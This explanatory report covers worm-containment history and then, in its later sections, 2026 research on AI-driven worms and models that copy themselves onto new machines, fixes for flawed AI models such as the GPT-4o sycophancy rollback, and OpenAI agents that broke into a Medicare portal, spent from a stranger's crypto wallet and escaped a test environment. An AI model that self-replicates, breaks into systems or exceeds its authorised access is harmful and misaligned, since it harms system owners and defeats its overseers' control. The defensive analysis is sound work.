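| Who filters | Paths between vulnerable machines that the filters cover | Machines infected after a day |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of customer networks, at their borders | 74.6% | More than 25% |
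| The 20 best-connected networks | 95.0% | A minority |
| The 40 best-connected networks | 98.2% | Less than 5% |
| Every machine | 100% | Less than 1% |

A few dozen large providers do more to contain a worm than thousands of smaller networks because they can also filter traffic passing through them. But at 100 probes a second, even the 100 best-connected networks could not keep infections below 18 per cent, however quickly they reacted. About 1.1 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines bypassed their filters. Through those paths alone, infections would still double roughly every two hours, or about eleven times in a day.

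In *Fundamental Limits on Blocking Self-Propagating Code*, an early presentation of this work, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2002) offered two more hopeful points. Providers that take part may be able to save themselves even if the rest of the internet fails. Content filters can also be installed before anyone has written the worm, which eliminates reaction time, because a known flaw can be enough to show what an attack on it must look like.

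### Rate limits, firewalls and divided networks

A rate limiter restricts how many new addresses a machine can contact in a given time. Most computers contact few new addresses in normal use, whereas a scanning worm tries as many as it can, so the limiter works without information about the particular worm. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and Testing a Virus Throttle*, report that their version at Hewlett-Packard took less than a second to stop a real worm, Nimda, from spreading. A limiter that only delays connections does little harm when it reacts to a legitimate program.

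However, rate limits slow a worm substantially only if nearly every machine has one. If all of Slammer's victims had been limited to ten new addresses a second instead of the average of 4,000, the doubling time would have been 57 minutes. If only half had been limited, it would have been 17 seconds, because the other half would have kept scanning at full speed.

In August 2004, Microsoft released Windows XP Service Pack 2, a large update that limited a computer to ten unanswered connection attempts at a time. Code Red made about 100 at a time, so the limit would have slowed it roughly tenfold. It would not have slowed Slammer, which sent its packets without opening connections. LIACS's *Maximum Half-Open TCP Connections* reports that the limit also slowed file-sharing programs, which contact many machines within a short time. By 2009 Microsoft had turned the limit off by default in newer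 systems, according to its *How to enable the half-open TCP connections limit in Windows Vista* (2009).

Rate limits miss worms that scan slowly or find their next targets in the infected machine's own records. *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, by Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, therefore combines rate limits with a system in which networks warn one another and start filtering once enough warnings arrive. A very fast worm can finish spreading before that happens, but rate limits slow it and give the warnings time to spread. In simulations with 1,000 machines in 100 networks, the combination worked substantially better than either defence alone, though a slow enough worm might not trigger either one.

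Critical networks can also limit a worm's damage by sharing out capacity so that a few machines can't use all of it, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) recommend in *Inside the Slammer Worm*. This would not have stopped Slammer's spread, but it would have kept one infected server from cutting off everyone else in the building.

A firewall on each machine prevents infection by rejecting traffic that the machine didn't request. Windows XP had included one since 2001, but it was off unless the owner or a setup program turned it on. In August 2003, days after a worm called Blaster began infecting Windows computers, Microsoft decided to ship XP with the firewall on. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003), Microsoft's director of security strategy, Steven Lipner, thought leaving it off had probably been right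 in 2001 but said that "times change". Service Pack 2 turned the firewall on in almost all configurations, according to CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004).

Microsoft's data suggest that Service Pack 2 greatly reduced infections. HITB's *Windows 15 times more resilient with XP SP2* (2005) quotes the company as saying that XP machines without the service pack were 15 times more likely to catch some of the most dangerous malicious software. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* gives later figures from Microsoft's removal tool, in which machines with Service Pack 2 made up 3 per cent of those cleaned and machines with older versions of XP made up 63 per cent, after adjusting for how often the tool ran on each system. But the service pack also turned on automatic updates and made the browser safer, and people who installed it were probably more careful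 to begin with, so the firewall's share of the improvement is unknown.

A firewall that is on by default blocks some traffic that people need. The service pack caused enough trouble for other software that Microsoft published the *Application Compatibility Testing and Mitigation Guide for Windows XP Service Pack 2*. Owners can allow particular programs through the firewall, but each exception also gives a worm a way in, and a server has to accept traffic for whatever service it provides.

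A firewall at the edge of a company's network can't replace one on each machine. As Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* points out, a laptop can pick up an infection on a hotel network and carry it back into the office. Dividing the internal network limits how far the infection can then spread. The hospital in the earlier example had 200 unpatched machines, and a worm that infected one could reach them all. If the hospital divided its network into 20 closed sections with ten of these machines in each, the worm would reach only ten. The division permanently inconveniences staff, who can no longer share files freely between sections, and every connection added for them weakens the barrier.

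Isolating machines only during an outbreak avoids this permanent drawback but does more harm if it is a mistake. During WannaCry, some uninfected English health trusts disrupted their own work by isolating their machines.

### False alarms

An automatic defence will sometimes respond to false alarms. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, wrote that the lowest false alarm rates worm researchers had reported were just over one a day. If a real worm arrives once a year, more than 99 per cent of such a detector's alarms are false. A person could easily check one alarm a day, but not within the two minutes that Slammer would have allowed. The organisation therefore needs an automatic response it can tolerate several hundred times a year, such as slowing down one computer for a minute, rather than one as disruptive as disconnecting a hospital.

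Better detection takes too long when a worm spreads fast. Chen and Heidemann, who worked on detecting worms in routers, note that systems that look for unusual traffic changes react sooner but usually raise many false alarms, while analysing packet contents takes too long to stop a new worm.

Requiring alarms from several networks, as Porras and colleagues' system does, removes many false alarms. Suppose ten networks each have one false alarm a day, lasting a minute. If a shared filter needs two alarms in the same minute, chance alone will trigger it about once a month. If it needs three, chance will trigger it about once in 47 years. These figures hold only if the alarms are independent. A popular program's update could make machines on all ten networks contact new addresses at once, and the filter would then block the update everywhere.

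Content blocking is less likely to block legitimate traffic if the filter looks for a well-chosen piece of the worm's code. But a worm that keeps changing its form has no such piece, and content blocking then works no better than source blocking. Shannon and Moore say that even padding packets to random sizes, as Witty did, complicated simple blocking.

### Welchia, the worm that installed patches

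On 18 August 2003, a week after Blaster appeared, someone released a worm called Welchia, also known as Nachi. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster, and downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, which had been available for a month. Some people at first thought it was a good worm.

Welchia did more damage than Blaster to several American government networks. Most agencies had got through Blaster's first week without serious disruption because they had patched as many machines as they could, according to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003). They had not finished when Welchia arrived. It caused the first serious shutdown of the network shared by the US Navy and Marine Corps. Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, repeated a report that three quarters of that network was unusable. An official at the Department of Veterans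 Affairs, which had ordered its staff to patch on 16 July, called the department's patch management "horrendous".

In September, Welchia got into the State Department's system for screening visa applicants, which was down for a few hours. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* (Naraine, 2003) reports that the department cut communications between its domestic and overseas offices to contain the worm.

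Welchia's author apparently paid little attention to the traffic it would cause. Blaster scanned slowly, but Welchia flooded the local network with short test messages to find machines. Most went to addresses near its own, so distant monitoring stations would see few of the infections, as NANOG, the network operators' group, noted. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that many computers in one company might download the patch at the same time, adding to the load. Welchia also restarted computers without the user's permission, which could interrupt whatever was running.

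Welchia's author may not have had good intentions either. Weaver and Ellis point out that the worm opened a back door on every machine it infected. They think its author had it install the patch to keep out competitors, as attackers often do with machines they have taken over.

Even a better-written counter-worm would have come too late. Weaver and Ellis simulated a malicious worm with 300,000 possible victims and released an equally fast counter-worm once the first had infected 30 of them (0.01 per cent). The counter-worm typically saved less than 3 per cent of the vulnerable machines. Because both worms grow at the same rate, the malicious one keeps its lead of about 30 to one until no vulnerable machines are left, and the counter-worm reaches roughly one machine in 31. Even if both started at the same moment, the counter-worm would save only half on average.

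Weaver and Ellis recommend patch management instead, in which every machine runs a small program that lets its administrator send it patches and filters. Such a system doesn't have to search for machines, so in principle it can be faster than any worm, and it reaches only machines whose owners have agreed to it. CrowdStrike's faulty update of 2024 reached millions of computers through such a channel in little over an hour. That is fast enough to get ahead of many worms, but the update also shows how much harm an untested emergency measure could do.

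A patch must also be tested and installed after it is sent. The IRS, the US tax agency, used automated tools to test and install the patch for Blaster's flaw and had still not finished when Welchia struck a month later. In an emergency, a filter that blocks one port for a few hours is easier to test and undo than a patch.

### Why fast internet-wide worms became rarer

After Slammer and Blaster in 2003, and Witty and Sasser in the spring of 2004, no comparable worm appeared until Conficker, four and a half years after Sasser. Marc Maiffret of the security company eEye said in 2005 that one quiet year meant little, because there had been about five major worms in five years (Naraine, 2005, *Sasser*). If major worms arrive independently at an average of one a year, 37 per cent of years will have none, but a gap of four and a half years will occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

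Safer software does not explain the gap well, since there was evidently no shortage of flaws or exploits. In the year after Sasser, Microsoft published 32 notices about critical flaws that attackers could exploit without any action by the user. eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* says that attackers wrote malicious programs for several later flaws of the kind Sasser had used, recently within days, but that none became a significant worm.

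Firewalls and shared addresses are a better explanation for the decline. Most home routers let several computers share one public address and discard incoming packets that none of them requested, so a random scan from outside doesn't reach the computers. In Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, network security expert Steven Bellovin gives these routers and personal firewalls as reasons for the decline, but offers no data. A later worm, Bozori, fits this explanation. It hit large companies with extensive internal networks and spared home users and small firms, according to iTnews' *Virus writers and hackers change tactics*. NotPetya also did much of its damage inside company networks.

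Automatic updates probably helped too. Microsoft said in 2005 that 200 million customers were installing patches automatically. But Conficker appeared four weeks after the patch for the flaw it exploited and still infected an estimated 10 million computers, so updates had left many computers vulnerable.

The last explanation is that criminals came to prefer attacks that avoid attention. Maiffret argued that a big worm prompts everyone to patch, which hurts people who make a living from unpatched machines. Schneier's *Attack Trends* describes how criminals could sell networks of hacked computers to spammers. Phillip Porras says in Scientific American's *What Conficker Reveals about Internet Crime* that earlier worm writers mainly wanted recognition, and that there was no strong way to make money from worms in the early 2000s. These are the judgements of people who followed the criminals closely,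 but nobody measured how many potential worm writers changed their minds.

Criminals can also make money from a worm, as Conficker's operators did by using it to send junk mail and sell a fake security program for $50. Ransomware removes much of the reason to hide, because the victim has to notice the attack before paying. If firewalls and shared addresses account for most of the decline, the protection should last as long as they stay in place. To the extent that the protection came from criminals' preferences, it can disappear whenever an easily noticed worm makes more money, as WannaCry's creators apparently thought theirs would.

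## Worms that use AI models to choose their attacks

Slammer, WannaCry and the other worms described so far each carried only the attacks its author had chosen before release. Once owners had patched the few flaws those attacks used, the worm ran out of machines to infect. In 2026 researchers built worms that use an AI model to examine each machine they reach and work out an attack that suits it. If one attack fails, the worm tries another, so no single patch protects against it.

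As of October 2026, no worm that uses an AI model to choose its attacks seems to have appeared outside a laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), which reviews evidence published up to 5 August, lists the AI-driven worm only as a laboratory result, although AI agents have bypassed their limits in several real incidents. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

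### A week on a network of 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete experiment. The researchers released their worm on an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and smaller connected devices, which they had given weaknesses common in company networks. The worm used an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run, and which was small enough for a single graphics processor. Infected machines that had a graphics processor ran the model for those that didn't. In each of 15 trials, the researchers let the worm run for seven days without intervening.

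| Outcome | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws correctly identified | 31.3 | |
| Machines taken over | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines to which the worm copied itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper reports the worm took over 73.8 per cent of the network, but this figure apparently comes from dividing the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 flaws instead of by the 33 machines. The longest chain of infections had seven generations, and the average was about five.

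This is very slow compared with earlier worms. If the outbreak began on one machine and reached 20.4 others in 168 hours, the number of infected machines doubled every 38 hours on average. The doubling time was probably shorter at first, when more machines were still uninfected. The number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, about 16,000 times as fast as the 38-hour average.

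Guan and colleagues worry more about the low cost of these attacks than their speed. Until now an attacker could pay specialists to study one organisation, or release a worm cheaply and hope that enough machines had the right flaw. Their worm adapts its attacks and does its computing on the victims' machines, so each additional victim costs the attacker nothing. A small firm with an unusual mix of software, which may have been safe because nobody would spend a week studying it, would lose that protection.

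### Why patching one flaw no longer suffices

The hospital in the WannaCry example had patched 96 per cent of its 5,000 computers against one flaw, which left 200 open. Suppose that a worm can use any of ten flaws, and that the hospital has patched each of them on 96 per cent of its computers, independently of the others. The share of computers with at least one open flaw is then

1 − 0.96^10 = 34 per cent

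or about 1,680 machines. To get back to 200, the hospital would have to patch each flaw on 99.6 per cent of its computers. In practice the same neglected machines tend to lack several patches, so the true number would lie somewhere between 200 and 1,680. Some weaknesses, such as a badly configured server or a password that several machines share, are not mistakes in software at all, and no patch removes them.

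NotPetya used stolen passwords to infect machines that had every relevant patch, so Guan and colleagues overstate the contrast with the past when they write that patching a worm's fixed set of flaws has always been enough to interrupt its spread. But NotPetya's author had to choose its methods in advance, and a defender who studied one copy could learn them all.

The worm also exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model had been trained, by using the public security notices that tell owners what to patch. WannaCry broke out 59 days after the patch for its flaw was released. With a half-life of 30 days and 10 per cent of machines never patched, the formula given earlier puts the share of machines still open at 94 per cent after three days and 33 per cent after 59 days. A worm that used new flaws within three days of the patch would therefore find almost three times as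 many open machines as one that came as late as WannaCry.

Three flaws on a test network don't show how often this would work or how soon after a notice appeared. Slow spread would also give owners time to patch. At a doubling time of 38 hours, a worm would need about 26 days to grow from one infected machine to 100,000. If unpatched machines had a 30-day half-life, many owners would have installed the first patches by then. But the worm could meanwhile start using newly announced flaws, for which patching had barely begun. An organisation's risk then depends on how its usual patch lag compares with the time to exploit each new flaw that affects it.

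### Models that copy themselves

A worm that relies on a model running on a provider's computers stops working when the provider closes the account. Closing an account doesn't stop a worm that carries its own model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Two other groups therefore tested whether AI models can install working copies of themselves on new machines.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to break into a web server and start a working copy of a model there. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no further defences. The main results exclude runs in which the model refused the task, so the table also gives the success rate over all runs.

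| Model | Type | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hosted | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Hosted | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

The hosted models could not copy themselves because their weights stay with the provider, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. Their results therefore measure skill at the task, not self-replication. Claude's success rate rose from 6 per cent for the May 2025 version to 81 per cent for the February 2026 version, which suggests that open-weight models will improve quickly too. All these models are now several generations old.

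In a separate trial, the smaller Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then to Finland and then to India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The three steps took two hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

An outbreak grows whenever the average infected machine infects more than one other. If one attempt in three succeeds, each copy needs only slightly more than three suitable targets. With the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell to 9 per cent at the second step and 6 per cent at the third, so each copy would need between 11 and 17 targets. Real servers are usually harder to enter than the ones tested, which raises the number further.

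In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether small models could spread across much cheaper machines, such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (individual weights) set up a working AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. This setup produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a text of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes. Planning a break-in can require many such texts.

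The test of spreading used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that only one of the open-weight models, the fairly large GLM-5.2, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Leaving notes for later copies raised success at one part of the task from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent.

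Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). They also expect an AI-driven worm to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to eradicate because it would have no central point to switch off.

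### The sceptics' case

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system project Rocky Linux, said that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". Its test software launched the AI programs, the researchers told them to spread, and the imitation devices let anyone in without a password. The model in charge ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Zhou and Freeman disclosed the missing password and the separate server themselves, and they call the result an upper bound on what would happen with real devices.

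Kurtzer is right that this test showed no break-in and no worm that could run entirely on cheap devices. The objection that the researchers told the programs to spread matters if the concern is a model spreading without being told to, but much less if it is a criminal, who would give the same instruction. The objection about passwords does not apply to the tests by Guan and colleagues or by Palisade, whose programs had to find and exploit a flaw in each machine.

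Those two studies have a different weakness, because the researchers had planted the flaws. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared many of Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. O'Reilly thinks the outcome could look far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. None of the networks had staff trying to stop the worm. Over seven days, or even two hours and 41 minutes, an alert team would have had many chances to notice it.

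Model size is another practical obstacle. Security experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller Qwen model takes up 54 gigabytes, more than 140 million times Slammer's 376 bytes. Sending one copy would fill a one-gigabit-per-second connection for about seven minutes.

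That is less than the experts' hundreds of gigabytes, and only machines with a suitable chip need a copy. Guan and colleagues also left out anything that would help their worm hide, to avoid giving criminals a more effective worm, so theirs may be easier to notice than a criminal's. The size of the difference is unknown because nobody has published a test of such a worm against a network with working monitoring and people to respond.

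### Defences that don't depend on the flaw

A defence against a worm that varies its attacks has to work regardless of which flaw the worm uses. Guan and colleagues recommend isolating parts of a network and using "zero trust" more widely, in which a machine must prove it is entitled to each connection, even inside the company.

Dividing a network can end an outbreak even if some infections still get through. Suppose that an infected office computer infects on average a other office computers and b servers, and an infected server infects a other servers and c office computers. From one generation to the next, the number of infected machines eventually grows by a factor of

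g = a + √(b · c)

With a = 0.5 and b = c = 0.6, the worm could not keep spreading within either group alone, but g is 1.1, so the outbreak grows. If stricter rules for traffic between the groups reduce b and c to 0.1, g falls to 0.6 and the worm dies out. Matsuoka gives a similar example for attacks that pass between AI agents, in which isolation and measures against lasting infection reduce the factor from 1.092 to 0.381. Both examples use assumed inputs, and a company would have to estimate its own.

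A worm can use stolen passwords and access keys to enter machines that have no flaw, so staff should cancel any that an infected machine held. They should do this from a clean machine, and soon, because cancelling a password does not remove a worm that has already used it to enter another machine.

Isolating infected machines also still works, and the worms tested so far spread slowly enough for people to do it. Filters that look for a piece of the worm's code are less promising, because the attack differs from one machine to the next. In a worm like that of Guan and colleagues, most infected machines would depend on the few with a graphics processor, so disconnecting those few would leave the others without a model until the worm found another suitable machine. A company can also watch its machines with graphics processors for unexplained work, and stop servers from downloading large files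 they don't need.

Guan and colleagues suggest using the same technique for defence, in a program that searches a company's own network for weaknesses and fixes them. The program would not need a complete inventory, so it might find a forgotten server like Equifax's dispute portal. But it would also install patches on systems where nobody had tested them, and the company would have to decide which machines the program may change without human approval.

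## Whether a fix to an AI model reaches the copies in use

AI models need corrections after release, just as other software does. A model may flatter its users, invent facts or help with a request it should have refused. A model that works as an agent, taking actions on a computer by itself, may break into a website to finish a task. Its maker can respond in several ways:

| Fix | What the maker does | Main weakness |
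|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction | Rewrites the hidden text that the model receives before each conversation | The model may not follow it |
| Added filter | Runs a separate program that checks requests and answers | It misses some reworded requests and blocks some harmless ones |
| Retrained weights | Trains the model further, for instance on examples of better behaviour | Part of the fault may remain, and new faults may appear |
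| Withdrawal | Returns users to an earlier version or shuts the model down | Users also lose the improvements |

An ordinary patch changes particular lines of code, and a single message can often show whether it is installed, as in Rescorla's survey of OpenSSL servers. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and usually nobody can identify which ones cause a fault, so the maker can only retrain the model and measure how often the fault still occurs.

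Such a measurement can't prove that the fault is gone. If it does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate may, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 3,000 trials that is about one in 1,000. A service that answers 100 million similar requests a day could still fail on 100,000 of them. Someone who wants the model to fail can also keep rewording the request. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a program that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

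### Hosted models and the GPT-4o rollback

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user without asking them to install anything. OpenAI did this twice within a week in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates:

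- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began sending out the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** It was clear to the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instruction to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, probably the same day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

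ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time. OpenAI corrected the fault for everyone within about five days of introducing it, and roughly three of those days passed before the company was sure there was a fault. It could have switched versions faster, but it spread the change over a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. By comparison, Chrome, the program patched fastest in Nappa and colleagues' study, took a median of 15 days to get a patch to half of the computers running it.

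The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. No single change was clearly at fault, so the company could not fix the problem by removing one. It restored the whole earlier version and continued testing other fixes, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

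A small group of users had tried the update first, as in a staged rollout, and they seemed to like it. If an update crashes computers, the first group's machines send an alarm or stop responding, but an update that makes a model flatter people may raise its ratings. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy before release and trusted the users' reaction. It later called that the wrong decision and said it would add such a test. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a software outage, "except here the incident in question was an AI personality bug". OpenAI and CrowdStrike each wrote the account of their own incident.

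### Customers who stay on an old version

Companies that build products on a hosted model can often choose a dated version that the provider leaves unchanged, because a new version may answer differently and break the product. A developer who had chosen a GPT-4o version from 2024 did not get the sycophantic update, but would not have received a correction for a fault in the 2024 version either. Such customers have a patch lag even though the provider owns every machine the model runs on.

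The patch lag for hosted AI models has a limit that ordinary software lacks, because providers retire old versions. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's traffic still goes to an old version, and half of what remains moves to the new one every 90 days. After a year, about 1.8 per cent is left. If the provider then switches off the old version, that share drops to zero, so f, the share of machines that never get the patch, is also zero. Microsoft could only stop sending patches for Windows XP, and people went on using it.

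Providers have to give customers time to adapt, and Anthropic says it gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. A short notice period limits how long a known fault stays in use but leaves less time for testing, as a short deadline for an ordinary patch does. Users may also resist losing a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

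### An open-weight model and its descendants

The maker of an open-weight model has no list of the people who hold copies, no channel for sending them a correction and no way to delete what they have downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists this among the risks of such models, along with the ease of removing safeguards. The maker can publish a better instruction, a filter or retrained weights, but each holder decides whether to download and use them.

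Modified copies of a released model can spread within days. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, along with six smaller models trained on R1's answers. About a week later, the company Unsloth released a compressed version that stored most weights with fewer digits, which reduced the files from about 720 to 131 gigabytes. By then, people had uploaded more than 500 models derived from R1 to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted 2.5 million downloads of these derived models, five times the number for the original.

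On 28 May DeepSeek released a new version of R1 that, by DeepSeek's measurements, invented facts roughly half as often when rewriting or summarising text. Users of DeepSeek's service got it automatically, but people who had downloaded R1 had to notice the announcement and download several hundred gigabytes again. DeepSeek updated only one small model at the same time, so owners of the six earlier ones had no direct replacement. To update the hundreds of other derived models, each maker would have had to repeat the compression or additional training.

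The chain of people who adapt AI models resembles the supply chain that delayed the Log4j fix, but they are under even less pressure to pass a fix on, since many are hobbyists with no customers. If a fix has to pass through three such people, and each has a 50 per cent chance of passing it on, it reaches the end of the chain one time in eight.

A correction can also be lost when someone compresses a model or trains it further. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's model answered such questions, but a compressed copy again refused some of them. Further training, known as fine-tuning, can have a similar effect. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi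 et al., 2023) reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid much of its safety training. Even harmless data weakened that training somewhat. Anyone who adapts a corrected model therefore has to test for the old fault again.

Superseded models stay popular for a long time. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, still had millions of downloads a month on Hugging Face in 2025. Many of its users are researchers who need an old, small model. The download figure overstates its use, because automated software tests may download the same file every time they run. Download counts also leave out copies that people fetched years ago and still run. Nobody can calculate a patching curve like Heartbleed's for an open-weight model, because most copies don't answer requests from the internet.

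### Who benefits when nobody can impose a change

The lack of an update channel also protects people who hold their own copies of a model. Perplexity could make a correction that DeepSeek had no intention of making, and a hospital that runs its own copy won't have an update from the maker suddenly cause the model to flatter patients. After the GPT-4o rollback, the Marketing AI Institute quoted its founder, Paul Roetzer, as saying of such an update, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back". That is true for the maker, but a holder who kept the old file can return to it in minutes, and would have received the bad version only by downloading it.

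How much the lack of an update channel matters depends on whom a fault harms. A company whose model invents facts has a good reason to install a better version. But if a model helps with cyberattacks, the people most likely to exploit this would have to install the fix themselves, and they won't. This differs from ordinary patching, where the owner of a vulnerable server is rarely the person attacking it. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to make safeguards against deliberate misuse by people who hold copies work before release, and defenders have to assume that every ability a model had at release will remain available.

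The provider of a hosted model can update it for hundreds of millions of users in a day, so a harmful change can reach everyone as fast as a fix. Customers can't inspect the change and often can't refuse it.

### The servers around the model

An AI model needs other software to run it, connect it to the internet and let it use tools. This software also has flaws that need patching, so the people who run it have the same patch lag as everyone else. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on some servers. The security company Wiz reported it on 5 May 2024, and Ollama's developers released a corrected version three days later. On 10 June, Wiz still found many vulnerable copies reachable from the internet.

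Attackers have also exploited such flaws. In spring 2025 Langflow's developers fixed a flaw in the software, a tool for building AI agents, that let anyone who could reach the server run code on it. About five weeks later CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The security company Censys counted only 466 Langflow servers open to the internet, far too few for a worm that scans at random to spread quickly. At Slammer's 4,000 scans a second, an infected machine would need about 38 minutes to find one.

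The numbers for Ollama are much larger. In September 2025 Cisco's Talos group found more than 1,100 exposed servers in a short search, about a fifth of which would run a model for anyone who sent a request. In January 2026 researchers at SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 machines in 130 countries, seen over 293 days. The second count is higher mostly because the search was longer and more thorough. Many of the 175,000 machines appeared only briefly, so the number reachable at any one time was much smaller. An exposed server may also be fully patched. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, so even an up-to-date copy can let strangers use the model if its owner opens it to the internet.

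Updating the software that runs a model does not update the model. An owner can install the newest Ollama and still run weights from 2024. A complete inventory therefore has to list the version of the program, the version of the model and, for a derived model, the model it came from.

### What European law requires after release

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties that continue after release. They must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents and possible corrections to the authorities without undue delay. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that they also need a written policy for managing these risks. OpenAI has published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for the models that the Act covers.

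The Act sets no deadline in days for repairing a model, so it has no counterpart to CISA's three-day limit. Its accompanying code of practice does set a deadline for first reporting an incident, which is two to 15 days, depending on the harm, after the provider learns that its model was involved. A provider that does not look for incidents may therefore leave them unreported without missing a deadline, although the Act's other duties should make it look.

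The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order could take effect within hours for a hosted model. If the model is open-weight, the order could remove the official download and perhaps the copies on large sharing sites, but not the files on people's own computers. The law also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and in 2026 some of the most serious incidents happened at that stage.

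### How long misbehaving agents ran in 2026

By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its AI agents did things that nobody had authorised. Most dated from May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Three of them, all during training or testing, had very different detection times:

| What the agent did | Date | When OpenAI noticed |
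|---|---|---|
| Broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August, up to 54 days later |
| Made a payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | In September, at least 67 days later |
| Sent questions to an outside chatbot from a closed test environment | 20 September | About 12 minutes after the first successful message |

OpenAI had asked the agent in the Medicare case to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages presented to parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, then turned to the portal. Within about an hour it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard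 Marles, said the agent reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. He called the impact relatively minor and the delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. It did not email the agency responsible for the portal until 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. For nearly three months after an AI agent exploited the flaw, the agency did not know about it and so could not patch it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the incidents and for its response.

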